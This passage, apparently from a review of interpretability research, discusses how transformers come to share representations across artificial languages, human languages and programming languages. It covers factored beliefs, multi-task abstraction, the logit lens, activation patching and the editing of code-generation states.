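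A network needs ten times as many sentences to become aligned when the mixing rate ε is a tenth as large. Suppose 200,000 sentences of four phrases each are enough at ε = 0.1. They contain about 80,000 swapped phrases. At ε = 0.01, it takes two million sentences to get the same number, and at ε = 0 there are no swapped phrases, however large the dataset. Doshi and colleagues trained transformers with many combinations of ε and P, and the boundary between aligned and unaligned networks followed the predicted line.

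The case of ε = 0 is more extreme than any natural text, since the artificial languages have no tokens in common. English and French both write "Paris" and "2026", and these shared tokens might help to align the two languages even without mixed sentences. Hinton's family-tree network had a similar link, because the English and Italian families used the same input units for "father" and "niece". Real mixing is also less regular than random substitution of phrases, so the formula can't reliably predict how large a French or Polish corpus needs to be. It does suggest that adding mixed text may align a rare language more efficiently than adding more text in that language alone. Doshi and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which artificial mixing during pretraining improved alignment between natural languages.

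### Separate beliefs about separate parts

Doshi and colleagues designed their theoretical network to give each belief its own block of dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier work on belief states by asking whether transformers arrive at this layout on their own.

Suppose two hidden machines run side by side and each is in one of three states. There are nine combinations, and an observer who keeps a probability for each needs eight numbers, since the ninth follows from the others. If what she knows about one machine never depends on what she knows about the other, she can keep a separate belief about each and multiply:

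P(a, b) = P(a) · P(b)

Each belief takes two numbers, so four are enough to represent both. In general, if process n has a hidden state of dimension dₙ, a joint representation needs (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1 dimensions, while a factored one needs only (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …. This saving in dimensions is a reason for a network to factor that the information bottleneck did not provide.

Shai and colleagues used five hidden processes, each of dimension three. A joint representation of all five takes 242 dimensions, while a factored one takes 10. At each step, every process produced one of three or four outputs, and the researchers gave each of the 432 possible combinations its own arbitrary token. Because the tokens themselves don't show that they have five parts, a network can learn the parts only from which tokens tend to follow which.

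After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's activity, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The dimensions that varied with each process were nearly at right angles to those that varied with the others. Even the vectors that the network assigned to single tokens, before any layer had processed them, had divided into parts that matched the five hidden outputs.

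The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, so its result alone cannot show a preference for factoring. A network with 480 dimensions, enough for either representation, also learned the factored one. Training did not include weight decay, so a penalty on large weights cannot explain the result. Recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from token to token, also tended towards the factored representation, though less clearly when they were larger.

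The processes do not have to be fully independent. Shai and colleagues arranged them in a chain where each depended on the outputs of those before it, and the transformer still factored its representation. The theory requires that separate beliefs remain separate after the observer sees the token.

Noise breaks this condition. Suppose random tokens replace a fixed share of the real ones, and an observer sees a token that would be surprising for two of the processes at once. The token may well be noise, in which case it carries no information about either process. The observer's beliefs about both processes now depend on whether the token was real, so they are correlated, and a factored representation cannot capture this correlation. When 20 per cent of tokens were random, the network still ended up close to the factored representation. With more noise, its representation first collapsed to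 about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps and only later expanded to capture the correlations.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards factoring, even at some loss of accuracy. The theory of deep linear networks suggests a simpler possibility, that the separate beliefs account for most of the predictable variation and a network learns the strongest patterns first. Both explanations fit the temporary collapse, and both imply that a network is more neatly divided early in training than later.

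The output layer may also favour factoring. When processes are independent, a token's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its parts. A transformer computes its output scores as weighted sums, so a separate block for each process suits this calculation. In these experiments, the belief about each process also corresponded exactly to a set of probabilities for its next output, so the results cannot show whether a network would factor beliefs that matter only for predictions further ahead.

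### Three functions in eight languages

A mechanism shared by many sources gives a further reason to factor. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) considers K sources that all use one mechanism, as programs in different languages use the same algorithm. A network could predict equally well whether it represented the mechanism separately for each source or once for all of them, but representing it once saves K − 1 copies. If 20 sources share a mechanism that takes 10 dimensions, and each source needs 5 more dimensions of its own, separate copies need 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, while a single copy needs 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

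To test whether training finds the more efficient arrangement, Christensen and colleagues created a small imitation of programming. Each sequence used one of three "functions" and one of eight "languages". The function determined the pattern of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. One function rarely repeated a symbol, another usually made every third symbol the sum of the previous two (wrapping around at 3), and the third drifted between periods that favoured different symbols. The language determined which tokens represented the symbols. Four times out of five these were tokens common to all languages, and otherwise they were unique to that language. The sequences also contained runs of blank tokens, which held no information about the function or the language.

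The researchers then tested for causal reuse. They gave the trained network a description of 36 tokens followed by four blanks, and blocked it from looking back at the description. Any later prediction had to rely on what the network had stored at the blanks. In a transformer, this consists of two vectors per token in each layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use to find and read the information there. Writing Z for all these vectors together, one can estimate the change that installs the function "sum" as

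Δ(sum) = average over the other languages of [Z(sum, language) − Z(unknown, language)]

The average leaves out the language being tested, so the change can work only if what it encodes carries over from other languages. The researchers estimated a change for each language in the same way, using the other functions.

The hardest test, composition, began with a description that revealed neither the function nor the language. The researchers added both changes to the blanks and checked whether the network predicted the right patterns in the right tokens. An ideal observer with no information about the function or language would pass about 3 per cent of the time.

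The result depended heavily on how far back the network could attend. One version could attend only to the current token and the seven before it in each layer, and its success rate was 0.99. The other had dense attention, which covers all earlier tokens in the sequence, and its success rate was 0.09. Yet both had prediction losses within 0.001 nats of the best possible.

This result does not rule out a shared representation in the dense network. When Christensen and colleagues gave it a description that stated the function and language clearly, and then blocked its view as before, it passed only 0.08 of the tests. It had stored almost nothing at the blanks to combine. A network that can always look back at the description does not need to copy its contents forward, as a network with a short window must do before they pass out of reach. The test could not show whether the dense network represented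 each function once or eight times at the description's own tokens. The dense network also had four layers, while the short-window network had eight, which may have contributed to the difference.

The dense network shows that a network can predict accurately without having a reusable state where an investigator looks. This matters for Christensen and colleagues' tests of large code models, which also intervene at tokens after the description.

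The other network's success is a limited test of the theory. The network had only 64 dimensions, while one copy of everything would take about 20 and eight copies about 200. Eight separate copies would therefore have had to overlap, and the experiment does not show what a network with enough dimensions for all of them would do. The common tokens also made alignment easy. Each sequence switched constantly between tokens used by all the languages and tokens used by only one, which linked the languages much more tightly than the occasional swapped phrase did in the experiments of Doshi and colleagues.

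Using interventions is still a considerable advance on reading beliefs out with linear regression. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites earlier cases in which an investigator could decode a world model from a network's activity, but the model was incoherent or the network did not maintain it. Christensen and colleagues showed that the network's own later computations could use what they had inserted.

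### Many tasks, the same latent variables

Training on separate sources can give a network repeated use for the same structure, and so can training it to perform many tasks on each input. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied whether training on many tasks gives each latent variable a direction that stays the same in every context, which Yang and colleagues measure as abstraction.

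The inputs in Johnston and Fusi's experiments had five latent variables, which a first network had scrambled into a code of nearly 200 dimensions. A second network learned multiple yes-or-no tasks from this code. Each task divided the space of latent variables in two with a randomly placed flat boundary, so its answer depended on a weighted sum of all five. To test the second network's representation, they trained a simple classifier on its activity for one half of the space and applied the classifier to the other half.

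With a single task, the network kept little except the answer, so inputs with the same answer merged almost completely. More tasks forced it to keep more distinctions, and because every answer depended on the same five variables, it could represent those variables once and use them for all the tasks. With eight tasks, the classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time on the half it was not trained on. With nine, a linear readout trained on one half also predicted the variables' values well in the other half (r² above 0.8), although the tasks only required the network to identify which side of a boundary an input was on.

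The explanation is similar to that for the modes of the item-property table. The answers to P tasks form a list of P numbers. If the answers all derive from D latent variables, most of the variation in that list lies in about D dimensions, or P if there are fewer tasks than variables. Training strengthens the part of the representation that matches this variation. That part grows faster than any part useful for only one task, because several tasks depend on each of its dimensions.

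The tasks must depend on the same variables in related ways. Johnston and Fusi also tested tasks that divided the space of latent variables into a grid and assigned each cell a random answer. The answers to different grid tasks had almost nothing in common, and the network did not recover a linear code for the latent variables. But it did recover one when enough of the original tasks were included. With 15 original tasks and more than 45 grid tasks, the code remained strongly linear, and the network apparently added a smaller nonlinear part for the grid tasks. This suggests that a network can learn to represent a concept from text even if many of the predictions it must make are unrelated to that concept.

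Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that under certain conditions such a code must appear. Their network sees a series of noisy observations of a point and has to give, for each task, the probability that the point lies on one side of a boundary. If μ is the best estimate of the point after t observations, σ is the amount of noise, and the boundary consists of the points x where c · x = b, with c of length 1, the correct probability is

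p = Φ( √t (c · μ − b) / σ )

Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. One can run this formula backwards to find how far the estimate lies from the boundary:

c · μ − b = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ/√t is 0.1 and there are two latent variables. The network gives a probability of 84 per cent that the first variable is above 0, and 2.3 per cent that the second is above 0.2. The estimate of the first variable is therefore one σ/√t above its boundary, at 0.1, and the estimate of the second is two σ/√t below its boundary, at 0. The two probabilities together determine the estimate (0.1, 0). Determining the estimate for D latent variables in this way takes at least D tasks whose boundaries face in sufficiently different directions.

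A network that gives correct probabilities must contain the estimate, since one can calculate it from the outputs. The network also represents the estimate approximately linearly, because it computes each output by passing a weighted sum of its activity through a curve much like Φ, and inverting the curve recovers the weighted sum. The proof requires noise because without it the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, which reveal the side of the boundary but not the distance from it.

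In experiments with two latent variables, Vafidis and colleagues trained a linear readout on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. It was almost as accurate as one trained on the whole space (r² of 0.96 versus 0.97). Small transformers did well with only as many tasks as latent variables, while recurrent networks improved with more tasks. When training was noisier, the networks needed fewer tasks to generalise equally well. The guarantee requires noise, but a network may find a linear code without it, as Johnston and Fusi's networks did.

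Predicting the next token is formally one task, but estimating each token's probability from the context can act as a separate task. Whether this aligns two languages depends on which tokens' probabilities the model must estimate from contexts in both languages. In the experiments of Johnston and Fusi and of Vafidis and colleagues, the networks mapped all inputs to the same set of outputs, so one direction per variable had to work for every input. In a bilingual model with two separate vocabularies and no mixed text, no token prediction would require the codes for the two languages to use the same directions.

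## What do language models share across human languages?

Natural languages overlap in ways that the unmixed artificial languages did not, so there is some reason to expect large language models to align them. But the models could still do much of their processing separately for each language. In a plain-language account of its research, Anthropic asks whether its model runs a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" in parallel or uses a common core for every language.

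### One sentence in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' and its French and Chinese translations. The paper's main tool is an attribution graph, which maps the features active on a prompt and estimates how strongly each one affects the others and the output.

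Near the input, the three versions have little in common. The French word "contraire" is split into several tokens, which the model combines before activating features for the general idea of an opposite. Other early features are specific to a language, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French. In the middle layers, antonym features at the final token combine with features for small size at "petit" to activate features that promote words for "large". Near the output, language-specific features lead the model to produce "grand" in French or "大" in Chinese.

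The multilingual parts of the graphs contained 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential features. The computations in the three languages therefore overlap a good deal but are not identical.

Interventions showed that the operation, the word it applies to and the output language can be changed independently. When the researchers suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also taken from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. These results show causal reuse of features across languages and suggest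 a factored representation, in which the operation, word and language are represented separately.

The answer switched in each language only when the synonym features were raised to about four times their strength in the original English prompt, and the researchers used six times. The antonym features also act partly by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. The method cannot trace this important step, so the graphs leave it out.

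### How much is shared, and in which layers

To see whether this holds for ordinary text, the Transformer Circuits Thread study used paragraphs on many topics, each with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages, the researchers counted the features active anywhere in both versions and divided by the number active in either:

overlap = features active in both / features active in either

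If 60 features are active in the English version of a paragraph, 50 in the French one and 30 in both, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. The researchers compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were more often shared, as the grammar theory of Doshi and colleagues predicts. Overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

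Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report in *Circuits Updates* that overlap between translations also rises as the text gets longer. A longer text gives each feature more chances to become active by accident, which could have explained the rise. To check, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. The last sentences are not longer on average, but the model reads them with the rest of the paragraph as context. Paired last sentences usually shared more features than paired first sentences. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first.

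Both results suggest that the model gradually builds up a representation of what a text is about, and that much of this representation is common to both languages. This gradual buildup would mean that overlap scores are comparable only for texts of similar length, and that tests on isolated words or short sentences may understate how much a model shares across languages. Jermyn and Gurnee present the work as preliminary.

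Acevedo and colleagues measured sharing between languages without using features, by applying Information Imbalance to translated sentences from books. This measure is 0 when one set of representations perfectly predicts the neighbours in another. In DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, the imbalance from English to Spanish was about 0.2 from roughly 40 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers, and rose suddenly in the very last layers. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest value was about 0.3, in a narrower range around 30 per cent of the way through. The larger model seems to share more between the two languages, though the models also differ in training data and design.

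No single token held most of the common content. For sentences of 40 to 50 tokens, the imbalance was lowest when Acevedo and colleagues compared about the last 20 tokens together. Adding earlier tokens raised it, probably because each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so tokens near the start hold little about the whole sentence. For texts of 100 to 200 tokens, the imbalance fell to about 0.05 once the comparison included around 50 tokens. In the layers where common content was greatest, vectors at distant tokens were also more strongly related to each other than in other layers, and earlier tokens predicted later ones better than the reverse.

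DeepSeek-V3's representations matched more closely for some pairs of languages than for others. English and Spanish matched better than English and Italian, and the lowest imbalance between German and Hungarian was 0.5. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the match depends on how much text in each language is online, and so probably on how much of it the model was trained on. Linguistic similarity does not explain the pattern well, because Spanish and Italian matched less closely than either did with English. But Acevedo and colleagues did not measure the training data, and the better-matched pairs all included English, so the results would look much the same if the common space were organised around English.

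### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models also use a common space for inputs other than human language. They took the name from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates meaning from separate regions for sight, sound and other kinds of information. They hypothesized that inputs with the same meaning lie closer together in the middle layers than unrelated inputs do, whatever their medium. They also proposed that this space can be partly interpreted in the model's dominant language, usually English.

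They tested the claim about closeness on 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. For each pair, they took the cosine similarity between the two vectors at the last token and subtracted the average for mismatched sentences. The difference was largest in the middle layers. This was true of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were trained mainly on English, of the mainly Chinese model Baichuan 2, and of BLOOM, a multilingual model with no dominant language.

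For arithmetic, the representation of "5+3" was close to that of "five plus three", as expected, because numerals and number words already have similar vectors at the input. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. Wu and colleagues then compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that labels the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. To rule out a match based only on shared words, they swapped the two names in the notation. The sentences were closer to the correct version than to the swapped one, although in BLOOM the difference was barely above chance.

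In models that accept images or sound, the internal representations of pictures were closer to those of their own captions than to those of other captions, and the representations of sound clips were closer to those of their own labels. Developers commonly build such models on top of a text model, so this is weaker evidence that varied data alone produces a shared space.

Wu and colleagues also used English words to change how the models processed other inputs. To make Llama 3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts more positive or negative, they added or subtracted the difference between its internal states for "Good" and "Bad". This worked about as well as using the equivalent words in the text's own language. For other media they made more specific changes:

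| Input | Change made with English words | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as "4=1+3" | Lower the number after the plus sign by one | Over 90% of expressions became, for example, "4=1+2+1" |
| Python code | Add a start value to a call that has only an end value | 67% of 159 calls |
| Image with two colours | Replace one colour with a third | Over 80% of 48 cases, with the other colour still named correctly |
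| Animal sound | Switch between mammal and non-mammal | The model's answer moved in the intended direction |

The image test is especially convincing because a general push towards saying the new colour would have affected the answers about both colours. In the arithmetic test, the model repaired the sum by adding "+1", which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the change affected its reasoning. But the model may have read the "2" it had just written and corrected for it. The percentages are also the best results over a range of strengths or layers, so they don't measure how well a typical intervention works.

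### Averaging a concept over languages

A change in sentiment does not show whether a model has one representation of a specific concept, such as a book. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this by patching between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. The source prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the target prompt for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the same place in the target prompt, one layer at a time:

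| Patched layer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At the last token, the model therefore determined the output language several layers before it retrieved the concept. The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the reverse when models recalled facts.

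The result fits two accounts. The model may represent the concept separately from the language, or it may have a German version of "book" and a special procedure for converting it into Italian. To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged the representation of a concept over several languages. If each vector is the sum of a common concept part and a language part, then the average over k languages is

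average = z(concept) + (1/k) × [z(language 1) + … + z(language k)]

If a model represents concepts separately from language, averaging a concept's representations across languages leaves the concept intact. If the two are entangled, the average should be a mixture that no language-specific procedure can use.

Dumas and colleagues took the vectors at the word to be translated from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and inserted their average at the corresponding word in a French-to-Chinese prompt. They did this from a chosen layer onwards, because information from that word continues to reach the last token over several layers. Llama 2 then assigned the right Chinese word a higher probability than when they inserted a vector from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages gave no such gain. They compare the effect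 to a majority vote. German "Schloss", for instance, can mean a castle or a lock, but Spanish "castillo" does not mean a lock, so averaging the two would strengthen their shared meaning.

One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, which may account for part of the gain. In a further test, Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged concepts into prompts that asked for a definition. The definitions were about as good as those the model gave when prompted with the word itself, or better. The French definitions avoid the problem with Chinese, because French was not one of the averaged languages. Dumas and colleagues also found the improvement in translation in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers designed to be multilingual.

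Dumas and colleagues used simple words, mostly for things one can draw, and did not test concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A shared representation of "book" also doesn't guarantee that facts learned in one language are available in another. Averaging the vectors from different languages would still work if each vector contained the English concept, so its success doesn't show that the shared part is language-neutral.

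### Features for grammar

Grammar is a harder test because languages differ in which distinctions they make and how they express them. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for shared features for properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and a separate probe for each property in each language. They then selected the 32 most influential features for each probe.

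Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One of the shared features was among the most influential for all 15 languages in the data that have grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in both models, although Llama 3's training text was more than 90 per cent English and Aya's was deliberately multilingual. This overlap therefore does not seem to require a balanced mix of languages, at least when the total amount of text is large.

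Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was influential in at least two languages. Removing all such features from Llama 3's activity cut the probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter that were influential in the most languages cut it to 64 per cent, so a small set of widely shared features accounted for most of what the probes detected.

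To test whether Llama 3 uses these features, Brinkmann and colleagues changed them while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For each property, they fixed the strength of a single feature, for example to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one. This often changed the intended property in the translation and rarely changed the others, but for some properties one feature was not enough. They often had to set the strength well outside its normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense.

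Their method may also overstate how much is shared. They trained the autoencoders mostly on English text, so a direction the model uses only for Finnish grammar might not have its own feature. They checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct activity in other languages, but a good reconstruction may still use English-based features to describe something specific to Finnish. Different properties also overlap. Masculine gender and singular number shared about 41 per cent of their multilingual features, perhaps because many languages mark both with a single word ending.

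### Is the common space English?

The present dispute began with Wendler and colleagues (2024), who used a technique called the logit lens. At its last layer, a model compares its vector h with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W h)

W is the table of output vectors, and softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a middle layer, which gives the probabilities the model would output if it stopped there. When Llama 2 translated words between two non-English languages, its middle layers favoured the English word, and only its final layers favoured the correct one. Wendler and colleagues argued that the model uses a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages. They did not conclude that it simply translates everything into English.

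Wu and colleagues extended the finding to ordinary text. As Llama 3 processed the openings of Chinese Wikipedia texts, the lens favoured the English translation of the next token from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan 2, Chinese was prominent in the middle layers even when the text was English. Other inputs also produced English words. After a comma in a Python list, for example, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "and" over the code that came next. In BLOOM, the lens mostly gave meaningless symbols even though translations had similar representations, so a model can have a common space that the lens cannot decode into any language.

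Nor does a clear English reading prove that the space is English. The lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, and it has no token for a concept that belongs to no language. Suppose a vector's first coordinate represents large size and its second represents the instruction to answer in Chinese. Let the output vector for "large" be (2, 0) and the one for "大" be (1, 3):

| State | Score for "large" | Score for "大" | Probability of "large" |
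|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only: (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Concept and Chinese: (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 2% |

The lens gives "large" a probability of 88 per cent even when the state contains only the concept and nothing about English. This is because the output vector for "large" lies along the concept's direction, while "大" also depends on a language signal that the model has not yet added.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to favor English in its output. In the antonym study, multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words than on words in other languages, which relied more on language-specific features. The English opening quotation mark also promoted English words indirectly, by suppressing features that would have suppressed them. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the "default output". They contrast this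 with Schut and colleagues (2025), who argue that models privilege English in the representations themselves.

The words that a lens returns can vary between models even when the models arrange concepts alike. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for the same concepts in different models, including Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It listed the 20 words that each concept's vector promoted most and calculated the overlap between models in the same way as for features above. The overlap was 0.028, which is small but well above the 0.001 expected by chance. The overlap for a concept was unrelated to how consistently that concept kept its place among the others across models.

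### Different probes, different languages

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared several ways of identifying a model's internal language on the same states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. They used the ordinary logit lens and a tuned lens, which first applies a learned conversion from each layer to the last one. They also used a method that fits a cluster of activity to each language and assigns new states to these clusters.

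On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens systematically gave much more probability to English than the clusters did, especially in the third quarter of the layers and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question. But the tuned lens and the clusters each have their own bias. Because the tuned lens learns to predict the final layer, it may reflect the language the model is about to write. The clusters come from activity on texts in each language, so they may respond to script or to the way words split into tokens.

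Bayazit and colleagues have no independent measure of the true internal language, so they cannot say which method is right. Comparing models using the same method is still informative. When translating between two languages other than English, Llama 2 gave the English word a high probability, Aya 23 a lower one, and Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three, the lowest. More multilingual models tend to show less English, although the pattern differs between models. In Apertus, the clusters sometimes assigned a state to a language that was neither English nor the language of the question.

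Results from two more papers are ambiguous in the same way. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 moved towards English tokens at earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese, but treats this lens result as only suggestive. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, on mathematics problems, the correct answer rose through the lens's rankings similarly in every language. States for widely used languages were more similar to those for English, which the paper interprets as a sign of an English-centred process. But a model may represent any two languages more similarly if it has seen a lot of text in both, and comparing languages only with English cannot rule this out.

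### Patching in newer models

Patching avoids some of the problems of decoding. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used it on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They chose passages that the model translated well between one pair of languages but badly between another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the state at the final token of the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they inserted the corresponding state from a different passage.

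When the successful prompt asked for English, patching had little effect before layer 15. Patching at layer 15 raised the output's similarity to the English translation by about 8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and patching at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. These figures were the same whether the inserted state came from the same passage or a different one, so the patch at layer 16 had transferred an instruction to write in English but no detectable content. From layer 17, a state from the same passage worked better than one from a different passage.

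In a reading-comprehension task, content also began to transfer between languages at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, then replaced its internal state in the second language with its state for the same question in the first. Accuracy was 22 per cent when they did this at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. Using states from other questions never raised accuracy much above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

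The jump at layer 16 is not enough to show that English is a default, because the prompts that supplied those states had asked for English. The better evidence is that the switch to a specific non-English language took effect only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer report the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with English first, then content, then the final language. Dumas and colleagues, however, could switch Llama 2's answer to Italian before the concept had appeared. The tasks and models differ, and some of Qian and Scherrer's comparisons involved closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, which a model may need more layers to tell apart.

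These results also suggest caution about studies that rely on sparse autoencoders. Adding a single direction to Gemma's activity produced the switch to English, but no set of autoencoder features reproduced it. Features in later layers clearly distinguished closely related target languages, but changing them at the final token did not change the output language. A search through features can therefore miss a signal that the model uses, or find one that has no effect at the point where the investigator intervenes.

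Even if a model's concepts are close to English, they may differ from those it would have learned from English alone. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language, after aligning the vectors of their English tokens. In 32 comparisons, adding a second language shifted the positions of English concepts more than those positions varied among the English-only models. For example, "wedding dress" could be closer to red or to white depending on the second language.

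## What do language models share across programming languages?

Programs allow a stricter test of whether a model has preserved meaning than translated sentences do. A translation is rarely an exact equivalent of the original, so someone has to judge whether the meaning is the same. A function in Python and one in Haskell can look quite different and still compute exactly the same thing, and researchers can check this by running both. Christensen and colleagues, whose network developed reusable states when trained on artificial programming data, tried the same interventions on large models that write real code.

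### Writing a program without the instructions

The researchers first tested whether a large model stores the task where they could edit it, by hiding the description as they had with the artificial data. Each prompt began with a description, such as a request for a Rust function that adds up a number's digits. It ended with a suffix of formatting instructions, which was the same for every task and replaced the blank tokens. After the model had read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked attention to the words that specified the task, so the model had to write the program from the keys and values at the suffix.

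Christensen and colleagues gave this test to 26 models tuned to follow instructions, with 31 tasks in each of 10 programming languages. Three of the tasks were invented procedures that no model could have memorised. A program passed only if it gave the right output for all six test inputs.

The best coding models still solved a substantial share of the problems with the block in place, while the performance of weaker models generally fell more. Coding skill may not be the reason, because the models that did well also tend to have layers that attend only to nearby tokens or carry a running state forward. Such models have to move information to later positions even without the block, like the short-window network trained on the artificial data. Versions of the models without instruction tuning did much worse, although they also needed a different style of prompt.

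The suffix can hold only a limited amount of information. When the researchers added instructions to a prompt for Gemma-4-31B, such as requests for certain variable names and comments, the model needed a longer suffix to write a valid program. It tended to lose the instructions that mattered less to the computation.

### Adding and subtracting parts of a program

Christensen and colleagues proposed that the state Z at the suffix is approximately a sum:

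Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(function) + Z_L(language) + Z_S(strategy)

Z₀ is common to all tasks, and the strategy is either iteration (a loop) or recursion (a function that calls itself). If this is right, most terms cancel when one subtracts the states for two functions in the same language:

Z(product, Java) − Z(sum, Java) ≈ Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum)

Adding this difference to the state for "sum of the digits in Haskell" should make the model write a Haskell program for their product.

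Christensen and colleagues call replacing one function with another in this way transport. Installation supplies a function when the prompt names only a language. Composition, as with the artificial data, supplies both to a prompt that names neither. To get a digit sum in Haskell by composition, the researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the function edit from every language except Haskell, as the average difference between prompts that ask for a digit sum and prompts that name no function.
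2. Estimate the language edit from every function except the digit sum, in the same way.
3. Add both edits at the suffix of a prompt that names neither, and run the program that the model writes on the six test inputs.

If the model writes a correct program, it has combined information from two sets of prompts, neither of which asked for a digit sum in Haskell.

### Which edits worked

Christensen and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, the three models that did best when they could not see the description. They added RWKV-7, a recurrent model with 13 billion weights, and, as a control, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and little training on code. The functions computed the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares and the count of even digits. They never used Python as the target language, because all the models write it by default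 and would have scored too well. This left 36 trials for each edit, or 72 when strategy was involved.

In the four main models, edits estimated from other programming languages had most of the effect of edits estimated from the target language. Composing a function with a language also worked well, but composing a function, a language and a strategy was much less reliable. The edits did not work in Pythia.

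Pythia may have shared representations of programs even though it failed these tests. Mistral-Small-3.2, a much more capable model, also mostly failed them. The edits were too weak to override the description when the model had access to it, and without the description the model wrote much worse programs in general. A model that fails these tests may store the task somewhere other than the suffix.

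In a measurement that did not depend on the suffix test, Christensen and colleagues had each model solve 20 tasks in every programming language. They then calculated how much of the variation in the model's activity came from the function and how much from the language. In the main models, the function explained more of the variation in the middle layers and the language explained more in the earlier and later layers, much as with translated sentences. Pythia showed signs of the same pattern, but the language explained more in every layer.

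The four functions are a narrow sample because each goes through the digits of a number and combines them. A later experiment tested a wider range of computations with changes such as doubling the result or squaring each digit first. For each target, the researchers estimated the change only from other functions, in other languages and with other wording. RWKV-7 wrote the correct program in 111 of 160 cases, Qwen3.6-27B in 88, Gemma-4-26B-A4B in 71 and Gemma-4-31B in 48. Random edits and edits for the wrong change never produced the intended computation. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program included the change but applied it incorrectly.

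The sum is only an approximation and holds best for small changes. In Gemma-4-31B, a "squaring" edit estimated from the digit sum also worked on the product and the maximum, but only within a limited range of strengths. When the researchers moved the state gradually from one function to another, the model's programs switched abruptly, and more of them were invalid near the switch.

In the main experiments, each edit was estimated from prompts with the same wording as the prompt it was applied to, which probably raised the success rates. The edits still worked in most cases when the descriptions were paraphrased, but less often.

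### One example, ten languages

If a model represents a computation separately from the programming language, it should be able to see a program in one language and write it in another. Christensen and colleagues showed each model a program followed by a fixed suffix of 39 tokens that asked for the same function. They copied the model's state at the suffix into a prompt that contained no example, and only then named the target language.

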